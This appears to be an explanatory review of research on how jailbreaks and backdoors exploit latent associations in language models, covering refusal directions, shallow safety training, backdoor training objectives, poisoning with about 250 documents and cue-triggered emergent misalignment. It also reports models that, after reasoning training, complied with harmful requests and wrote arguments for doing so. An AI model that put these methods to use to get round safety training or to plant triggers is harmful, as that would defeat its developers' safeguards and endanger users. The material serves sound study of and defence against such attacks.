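# How jailbreaks and backdoors use latent associations inside language models, and how defences target them

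## What jailbreaks, backdoors and latent associations are

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, using all the preceding text to score every possible next piece. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a poisoning. A jailbreak is an input that makes an unaltered, safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, because somebody has tampered with the model's training data or with its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a circumstance such as the year given in the prompt.

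Jailbreaks and backdoors both depend on latent associations, which are links a model has learned from an internal concept to a kind of output, without any instruction stating them. The most important one for safety runs from "this request is harmful" to a refusal, so the model can turn down a dangerous request without being told to. A jailbreak interferes with that link through the wording of the prompt. A backdoor adds a new link to the model, or a bypass around an existing one, before the user types anything.

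### From prompt to answer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token, and that vector then passes through a stack of layers. In Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted harmless triggers in it for research, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers, as Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to it, in two steps that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, write roughly like this (leaving out a rescaling step):

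- middle state = incoming state + output of the attention heads
- outgoing state = middle state + output of the feed-forward layer

Each step is an addition, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added. This lets researchers ask how much a single part of the model contributed to an answer.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, reads from the relevant ones, transforms what it reads and adds the result to the vector at the current position. A head cannot read from later tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The feed-forward layer, usually called the MLP, works on one position at a time. Each of its units responds to a pattern in the incoming vector by adding another vector, which is why some researchers liken the layer to a lookup table.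 After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal therefore starts when the opening words of an apology get high scores.

In a chat product, software wraps the user's message in a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens, before passing it to the model. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) gives an example for a Qwen model. A marker opens a system message that introduces the model as a helpful assistant, further markers enclose the user's question about how to play soccer, and the last markers open the assistant's turn and then its written-out reasoning. The tokens between the question and the answer are the same in every conversation. They carry no content of their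 own, but because they come after the request, attention heads can gather information from all of it there. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) hypothesizes that safety decisions rely too heavily on information collected in this region, and that this is partly why fairly simple attacks can disrupt them.

### Directions, probes and features

The numbers in a residual stream have no labels. The simplest way to find meaning in them is to look for a direction, which is a line in the space of internal activity along which a concept is represented more or less strongly. A researcher then takes the dot product of the direction and the residual vector to get one number, the activity along that direction.

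The best-known case is the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Researchers estimate it by comparing a model's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They test it by removing it, which stops the model refusing, or adding it, which makes the model refuse. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the refusal direction from a template token just after the user's instruction. The same comparison at the last token of the instruction gives a different direction, the harmfulness direction, which they treat as the model's recognition of harm rather than its commitment to refuse. Researchers can therefore measure the two sides of the association between harm and refusal separately.

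A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as the language of a text, from a model's internal activity. Probes take little compute, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a probe can read a property that the model doesn't use. A probe can also miss a signal that the model does use. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes that recognised ordinary French at every layer of Gaperon-8B. When a trigger was about to switch the output to French, the same probes classified the language as English through much of the middle and late layers, although the signal that would produce the French was present throughout.

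Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing a property to look for. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have individual units by packing them into overlapping directions, and an SAE is meant to separate them. It is a small, separate network that expands a residual vector into a list of numbers, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises both error in the rebuilt vector and activity in the list. The second penalty keeps most entries at or near zero, and each active entry adds its own direction, called a feature, to the reconstruction. A feature that raises the scores of words such as "food" appears to represent food, and a researcher can turn it up or down to see what changes. Zhang and colleagues list known faults of the method, including imperfect reconstruction, features that never activate,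 and broad features that can absorb narrow ones. The last seems a real concern for backdoors, since triggers are rare and narrow.

### An ordinary instruction that acts like a trigger

Backdoors can resemble a language model's normal behaviour. A LessWrong post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues gives the example of putting "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text, which makes a normal model answer in Spanish. This short string changes the whole character of the output, and without it the change does not occur. The post concludes that this is mechanically more or less a backdoor, and that it raises no objections because it is not malicious.

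The trigger in the Gaperon models, a phrase of three Latin words, switches English output to French. For both this trigger and the English instruction to answer in Spanish, some part of the network has to register the string, the effect has to reach the position where the answer begins, and the scores for words in another language have to go up. Training made the link between the word "Spanish" and the scores to raise, so that link is as much a latent association as the one from harm to refusal. The difference is that the instruction names the result the user wants, while nobody could guess the Latin phrase's effect by reading it.

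Hughes and colleagues conclude from this that a defender has to know which bad behaviour to look for. A model contains a nearly endless number of backdoor-like links, so a search for "any backdoor" will produce an overwhelming number of false alarms. Examining the mechanism alone may therefore not settle whether something is a backdoor, so the definition has to rest on how the link got there.

### What the attacker can touch

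NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's capabilities. An attacker may have query access (the ability to send prompts), control over some of the training data, control over the model's parameters, or control over outside resources, such as web pages, that the model reads while it works. A jailbreak needs only query access, and the attacker is typically the user, who acts entirely through the prompt. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and use its internals to search for effective wording, which sometimes works on closed models too. This is still a jailbreak because the model under attack stays as its developer left it.

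To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs control over training data or the model itself. Developers collect text from across the web and feedback from large numbers of people, and an attacker can slip material into either. An attacker can also alter a finished model and offer it for download. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) study this second case in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. Their hypothetical attacker trains the model with an objective that has one term for normal answers to normal prompts and another for the planted behaviour on triggered prompts. The planted behaviours in their tests range from answering harmful requests to refusing harmless ones, and one model gives unsafe advice only when the prompt mentions a certain country. The victim may be a user who downloaded the model without knowing that it has a trigger.

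The two categories meet in an awkward place. NIST's own example of a backdoor is a word that acts as a universal jailbreak for whoever types it. From the keyboard, that looks exactly like a jailbreak: a strange string goes in and a forbidden answer comes out. What separates them is a comparison with a clean copy of the model, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) turns that comparison into arithmetic. It crosses two models (clean and poisoned) with two inputs (without and with the trigger), and in each of the four cases measures the margin, meaning the score of the attacker's preferred output minus the score of the correct one. The total shift then splits into three parts:

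- the trigger effect, which is how far the trigger moves the margin in the clean model
- the weight effect, which is how far the poisoning moves the margin when no trigger is present
- the interaction, which is whatever appears only when the poisoned weights and the trigger come together

The effect of a well-made backdoor comes almost entirely from the interaction between the trigger and the altered model. A jailbreak string has its full effect on the clean model, so it would count as a pure input effect in this scheme.

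### Attack success rate

Researchers score jailbreaks and backdoors by attack success rate, the share of attacked prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the attacked prompts are the ones that contain the trigger, and the rate means little without a second measurement of how the model behaves when the trigger is missing. What counts as success depends on the attacker's goal, so a refusal is a success when the planted behaviour is to refuse harmless questions.

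Jailbreak success rates need more care than they usually get. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally counts goals achieved and doesn't by itself show how many attempts each goal took. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an established rival 31%, but the new method had 392 sampled answers per request to choose from and the rival had one. They calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

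Then there is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful compliance. If a is the true success rate, the rate a researcher should expect to measure is

measured rate = (true-positive rate × a) + (false-positive rate × (1 − a))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. Some test prompts also aren't harmful in the first place. The same researchers examined the ten prompts filed under political activity in one widely used set and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Success rates from different papers therefore mostly can't be ranked against each other, but a success rate is still the best summary available,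 and a large drop is meaningful when the judge, the prompts and the number of tries stay the same.

### Two routes to the same failure

An invented example shows how two attacks can have the same result for different reasons. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model's choice between refusing and complying comes down to one number:

refusal score = x − 1.5y

Here x is activity along the refusal direction, y is the strength of a separate trigger signal, and the model refuses whenever the score is positive.

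| Illustrative case | x | y | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 4 | 0 | 4 | refuses |
| Jailbreak | −1 | 0 | −1 | complies |
| Planted trigger | 4 | 4 | −2 | complies |

The jailbreak works by lowering x, while the trigger leaves x unchanged and outweighs it. If a defender finds a way to hold x at 4 on harmful requests, the jailbreak fails because the score returns to 4, but the triggered request still scores −2. Erasing y instead stops the backdoor but not the jailbreak. Less intuitively, an alarm that goes off whenever x is high would catch the triggered request, because the refusal signal is present but outweighed, and would miss the jailbreak, where x is as low as in harmless conversation.

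The four-way comparison also works with these numbers. The margin in favour of compliance is the refusal score with its sign reversed. A plain harmful request has a margin of −4 in both the clean and the poisoned model. Adding the trigger string leaves the margin at −4 in the clean model but raises it to 2 in the poisoned one. The trigger effect and the weight effect are therefore both zero, and the interaction is 6. The jailbreak raises the clean model's margin from −4 to 1 without any tampering with its weights.

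Real models are more complicated than the toy on both routes. Chua and colleagues measured three kinds of successful jailbreak and found that one lowered activity along the refusal direction, another lowered it along the harmfulness direction, and the third lowered both. The toy's single x combines these two signals, which can fail separately. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers that suppress refusal in six open models and found that, at most layers, the refusal direction stayed too close to its normal size for the difference to serve as a detector. This is consistent with a trigger that bypasses refusal and leaves it intact, but doesn't prove it, because the size of the direction in a poisoned model is a different quantity from the activity along it when a trigger is in the prompt. Training could also have taught the model to lower x directly in response to the trigger, in which case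 the two routes would be the same. The weight effect isn't always zero in practice either, since the poisoned models in that work also became noticeably easier to jailbreak by ordinary means.

### What "shared mechanism" can mean

Researchers who write that two attacks share a mechanism can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the attacks go through the same stages, in which the network recognises something, carries the result forward, and turns it into output. Kulumba and colleagues traced all three stages for the French trigger in Gaperon-8B. Early attention heads combine the Latin words into a signal at the last position, the signal passes through the middle layers, and the final MLP does most of the conversion into French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) makes a similar division among SAE features, and finds that features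 which detect a trigger are often useless for controlling its effect. Defenders can use the stages to decide where to look. But any behaviour that depends on something in the prompt, including following the instruction "Respond in Spanish", has to pass through them in some form, so finding them in two attacks does not show that the attacks are related.

A stronger claim is that the attack runs on components that also serve ordinary behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) listed the ten attention heads that matter most for a Gaperon trigger and the ten that matter most for output language in normal use. The overlap, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Chance would give less than 0.01. If this holds generally, defenders can monitor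 components that researchers already understand, but removing them will damage normal abilities. It may not hold generally, because *SafeSeek* (2026) found very little overlap between backdoor circuits and the components that serve benign tasks when it examined backdoors with other effects, such as jailbreaking and mislabelling, in Llama and Qwen models. The two studies used different models, planted behaviours and methods, so their results do not flatly contradict each other.

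The most useful claim for defenders is that different attacks involve the same internal directions, or common features. If so, one detector might cover attacks that nobody has seen yet. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a clean Qwen3-8B with backdoored versions of it and ranked SAE features by how far each had shifted. Five features were among the ten most shifted in at least two of the three backdoors used for the search. However, every attack in the comparison was a backdoor, including the one labelled "jailbreaking", which is a planted trigger for harmful compliance. The results therefore do not show that a prompt-only jailbreak of an unmodified model uses the same features.

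In the toy model, the jailbreak and the trigger reuse a component without sharing a feature. Both act through the final sum that also governs ordinary refusals, but one changes x and the other changes y.

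## Theory and training experiments: how these pathways form and why safety training leaves them

Jailbreaks work because a model's choice between answering and refusing depends on other things in the prompt besides whether the request is harmful, so an attacker can sometimes succeed by rewording it. Theorists have tried to work out where the dependence on these other things comes from and whether training could remove it.

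### Refusal-escape directions

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It treats a harmful prompt and its jailbreak version as two points in the space of input vectors, joined by a continuous path. Words change only in jumps, but vectors can change smoothly, so one can examine the effect of a tiny step at any point on the path. On this view, a jailbreak is a path along which the model still represents the request as harmful while its behaviour moves from refusing to answering.

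The account needs two objects. One is a set of input directions, U, along which a tiny step changes how harmful the model takes the request to be. Chen and colleagues assume that such a set exists around each harmful input, and that steps at right angles to it leave the reading of harm alone, at least to first order (ignoring effects that shrink faster than the step does). The other is g, the input direction in which a tiny step moves the model fastest from refusing towards answering. Their central quantity is what remains of g once U is out of the way:

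refusal-escape direction = g − (the part of g that lies within U)

In a made-up example, an input has two coordinates, the reading of harm depends only on the first, and g is (3, 4). The refusal-escape direction is then (0, 4). A step of 0.1 along the second coordinate raises the signal for answering by 0.4 without changing the reading of harm. If g were (3, 0), no such step would exist, and refusal would depend only on harm.

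Chen and colleagues prove that a small step that doesn't change the reading of harm can affect refusal only through this remainder. They also prove that the remainder is the exact sum of contributions from the attention heads, the MLPs, the rescaling steps, the additions that build up the residual stream, and a term they call the terminal source. The terminal source is the part of the choice between answering and refusing that the reading of harm still doesn't account for at the end of the network.

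The argument that training can't simply set the sum to zero rests on a second assumption, that all the quantities involved are real-analytic across a connected region containing both harmful and harmless inputs. This means that a power series describes each quantity around every point in the region. If two such functions agree on any small open patch, they agree across the whole region. Training can't directly adjust the contributions from rescaling, the residual additions or the terminal source, so the attention heads and MLPs have to cancel them. Cancelling them exactly on harmful inputs also determines what those layers do on harmless inputs. Unless good answers to harmless inputs require exactly that behaviour, no single set of weights can both achieve the cancellation and answer harmless inputs well.

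The theorem is conditional, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any particular model meets the condition. It also concerns the exact elimination of refusal-escape directions, whereas a defender only needs to make them too weak for any real prompt to exploit. The theorem doesn't quantify the trade-off involved in weakening them that far, and the existence of a direction doesn't guarantee that some string of actual words lies along it.

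Chen and colleagues tested five attack methods on five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with 100 pairs of refused and successful prompts for each combination. As a stand-in for U, they used the one direction that already controlled refusal on the original harmful prompt, which makes the refusal-escape direction zero at the start by construction. Padding the prompt with empty token positions was enough to make it clearly nonzero. Along the path to the jailbreak, it accounted for nearly all of the local shift towards answering, and the terminal source contributed most consistently. That large share is less striking than it sounds, because U here is a single line in a space of many thousands of dimensions, so most movements would fall almost entirely outside it. A comparison with failed jailbreaks and harmless rewordings, which they leave to future work, would be a much better test.

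### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an earlier, less mathematical explanation, in which safety training fails in two ways. With competing objectives, a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly into conflict with its training to refuse, and the model complies. With mismatched generalisation, a prompt takes a form that the model learned to interpret from its pretraining corpus but that never appeared in the much smaller set of safety examples, so the model can interpret the request but hasn't learned to refuse it.

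They designed attacks around each idea and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were current that spring. The attacks worked on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 from the companies' own red-teaming. As a control, the researchers reversed the meaning of a competing instruction but kept its form. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answers, so the attack depended on the instruction's content and not just on the presence of extra text.

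Those models are no longer in use, but researchers still use the labels "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalisation", even though they are loose enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks through competing objectives exploit the kind of side channel that their terminal source measures. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually. Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models bigger would not help by itself, because a larger model can process more kinds of input and safety training must cover all of them.

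Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, started from probability instead. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved mode and a well-behaved one:

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text)

Safety training makes α small. A prompt then acts as evidence about which mode is producing the text, and the weights of the two modes shift according to Bayes' rule.

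Suppose the unwanted mode has a prior probability of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999, and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely under that mode as under the other. Each sentence then doubles the odds. Ten sentences multiply them by 1,024, giving odds of 1,024 to 999 and a posterior probability of 1,024/2,023, or about 0.51. If better training cut the prior by another factor of a thousand, an attacker would need only ten more sentences to reach about the same probability.

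Their main theorem is a general version of this. For any α above zero, a misaligning prompt exists whose length in sentences is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

where β is the least evidence that a sentence supplies on average and ε is how close the model has to come to the unwanted mode's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the numbers above, β is ln 2, or about 0.69, and an ε of 0.1 gives a prompt of about 15 sentences. A fixed safety message at the start of the input raises the required length in proportion to its own length. Picking the best-behaved of n sampled answers adds only a term in ln n.

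Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, with disagreeable statements as the unwanted behaviour. Their fitted curve implied that about three sentences should be enough to trigger this behaviour, and the model's measured behaviour changed at roughly that length. They also estimated β to be about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes the bad mode rarer but also easier to single out.

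The idealisation is weak in several places. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt, and nobody knows how to extract such a component from a real model. Wolf and colleagues instead used a copy that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The doubling assumes that each sentence adds new evidence, which ten paraphrases of one sentence would not. The mixture also treats the prompt as text that the model might have written itself, whereas chat training separates the user's turns from the model's, so a nasty paragraph from a user may only be evidence of a nasty user. Their theorem about conversations partly accounts for this, since every well-behaved reply shifts the odds back towards good behaviour and the attacker has to write more. Finally, the theorem guarantees that a prompt exists but does not show how an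 attacker would find it.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) models attackers who make many attempts instead of writing longer prompts. It finds that their success doesn't follow the fixed power law reported in earlier work.

### Preference training steers around toxic components

In the mixture picture, safety training lowers α but leaves the bad mode in place. Experiments on the weights of trained models have found something similar, although later results have changed the details.

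In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language, rather than dangerous requests, in GPT-2 medium, a small and very old model. They trained a probe to recognise toxic text and looked for MLP units whose output vectors pointed the same way as the probe. Some of these units raised the scores of swear words and insults. Subtracting one such vector while the model ran cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

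Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The training set had 24,576 pairs, each with a clean and a toxic continuation of the same text. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors were still there and had hardly moved. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, where 1 means the same direction. Small changes across the layers had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic units less strongly. The researchers could restore the toxic behaviour by making those units easier to activate.

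Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, and found that a handful of toxic units can't explain most of the drop in toxicity. They used activation patching, setting the 256 most toxic units in each pre-DPO model to their activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP units. Slightly more than half of the units moved the model away from toxicity, enough to outweigh the others, which moved it closer. Patching all the units that had moved it away lowered toxicity further than DPO did in two models and almost as far in the other two.

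So the evidence still supports the claim that training makes the model bypass the components that produce toxic text, but not the claim that those components are a few identifiable units. A defender can't delete a behaviour by cutting out 256 units if they account for 3% of the effect. Toxic wording is also only a rough proxy for what attackers want from a jailbreak. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable Claude models lost less of their ability when jailbroken, which suggests that safety training leaves the underlying ability in place.

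### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions, from before safety training. It fed both versions of each model the same harmful answers and measured how far their next-token probabilities diverged at each position. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base version would.

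Multiplication shows why this can look like success:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

If training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer drops from 0.45 to 0.0009, and ordinary tests find almost nothing wrong. But anything that gets the model past its usual opening raises that probability to 0.9.

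The first few words of a response strongly influence the rest, even in a model with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 test requests. When Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with a short apology and the start of a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. The same words lowered Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A text that starts as a refusal nearly always continues as one, and the model learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training therefore only has to make the opening likely, which it does by linking the concept of harm to a few first words. The association learned in pretraining then produces the rest of the refusal.

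Qi and colleagues also explain why safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it produces itself, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never goes on to produce harmful text that the scoring could penalise.

To test the diagnosis, they wrote 256 of the missing examples, in which the answer starts harmfully for up to 100 tokens and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these, mixed with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table gives attack success rates before and after.

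| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer forced to start with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer forced to start with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix on the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was greatest against forced openings, which the training examples imitate, and the suffix attack still worked about half as often as before. Shallowness seems to explain a large part of this model's weakness, but not all of it.

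*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces its training material in stages. In three models, the staged version suppressed harmful tokens about three times as much overall and 2.7 times as much between tokens 20 and 100. The depth of safety alignment therefore depends on how developers train the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines whether a model still recognises harm partway through an answer. It inserts the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer and reads the model's internal activity there. At those tokens, a probe separated harmful from harmless answers more and more clearly as the answer went on. The separation was much less clear at the answer's own last token. The model's recognition of harm therefore persists far into the text, but its link to refusal weakens after the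 opening.

Later training can weaken the same link by accident. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models that had complied with under 5% of harmful requests complied with 60% to 95% after developers trained them to reason using material such as maths, code and puzzles. The retrained models could still classify the requests as harmful. In 20% to 60% of the cases where they complied, their written reasoning included arguments for doing so.

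### The training objective of a backdoor

Someone who plants a backdoor doesn't have to wait for training to leave a gap, because the training builds the pathway directly. The attacker's objective, with its one term for normal answers and one for the planted behaviour, looks like this when written with the standard fine-tuning loss:

loss = average of −log p(normal answer | prompt) + λ × average of −log p(planted answer | prompt with trigger)

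Each term is zero when the model gives the wanted answer with certainty and grows as that answer becomes less likely. λ sets how much weight the planted behaviour gets. An attacker who controls the whole training run can choose λ, but if the attacker can only slip documents into someone else's training data, the number of those documents determines the weight instead.

The first term hides the backdoor by penalising any change that appears without the trigger. Neither term specifies how the network should get from trigger to behaviour, so a trigger that lowers the refusal signal can reach the same loss as one that outweighs it. Ordinary safety training is a poor remedy because training on normal prompts with normal answers mostly repeats the first term, which a well-made backdoor already satisfies.

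An experiment by Qi and colleagues connects backdoors to shallow safety. They fine-tuned two chat models to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger followed the request. With the usual loss, attack success with the trigger reached 90.9% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 82.3% in Gemma-1.1-7B. When they added a penalty for departing from the original model, strong on the first five output tokens and weak afterwards, the rates were 10.9% and 1.9%. In these models, the backdoor depended on changing the opening of the answer, which many jailbreaks also exploit. This is evidence that the two attacks act at the same stage, though they may not use the same internal directions. The penalty works as a defence only if the defender controls the fine-tuning.

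### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, large models would be fairly safe, because an attacker who needed 0.1% of a very large training set would have to poison a lot of data.

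The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. With three random seeds for each setting, they trained 72 models in total. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

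The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, so a twentyfold difference in clean text had almost no effect on the result. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. A rare trigger probably also helps the attacker, because little in the clean data contradicts the new association.

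The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same when they repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, even though the training objective doesn't directly reward removing it. The speed depended on how the poisoned data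 had been mixed in.

### When clean data makes the poison work

Clean data hardly mattered in that study, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a backdoor does not form without clean data.

Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs never mention it. A copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that all contained the same name. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written in reply to prompts without the name. A new copy fine-tuned on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it didn't. Extra training alone doesn't explain this, because the same number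 of training steps on only the first set had no effect, and using twenty times as many of those lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

The effect also turned up where no subliminal learning was involved. All the rates below are with the trigger present.

| Planted trait | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, from number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
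| A 19th-century persona, from outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, from examples of gaming a test | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other handwritten digits as 7, in a small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result is the smallest and the most relevant to safety. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same prompt, so the poisoned data alone added very little.

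Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of credit. In the poisoned data the trigger and the task always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with the trait. It tends to credit the task, which is the larger feature, and the trait then stays out of sight in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, and that leaves only the trigger to take the credit. They put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

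L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger. At the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, the matched clean data raises L to at most 0.06.

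The experimental results mostly fit this formula. Removing the name from every prompt eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested, and so did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions. In the misalignment experiment, though, one set of general instructions still raised the rate somewhat, to 9.7%. Clarke and colleagues also point out that, contrary to the formula, Gemma-3-4b learned the German trait from poisoned data alone once it had about 50,000 examples.

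The formula suggests how the two poisoning studies fit together. When matched clean data is plentiful, the last term almost vanishes and L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, which is what Souly and colleagues observed. Their pretraining runs included a lot of clean text, and their fine-tuning sets contained one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one, so their models may have been on the flat part of the curve. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself can find nothing wrong, even though the same batch can plant a backdoor when it is part of the full training set.

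### Triggers that nobody planted

Developers often mix good and bad training data without any attacker being involved. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in *Conditional misalignment*. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can start to behave badly on unrelated questions. They tested three common remedies and found that each could leave misalignment that appears only when a cue is present.

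The first remedy is to dilute the harmful data with good data. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful, all of them for fish. On standard questions about other subjects, the model gave no misaligned answers, and its score on a test of truthfulness was unchanged. When the same questions were given a nautical setting, the model gave misaligned answers to three of them at rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7%. Nobody had chosen the sea as a trigger, but it was what distinguished the harmful recipes from the good ones.

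The effect was larger when insecure code was mixed into ordinary helpful chat. GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers to standard questions even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When a system message asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% and 43.3% with the same two mixes. Only the answer format resembled the training data, as the questions were no more about programming than before.

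Training on good data after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, didn't solve the problem either. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when prompts again had a code-like format. The later examples didn't contain this cue, so, as with a deliberate backdoor, training on them did little to change how the models responded to it.

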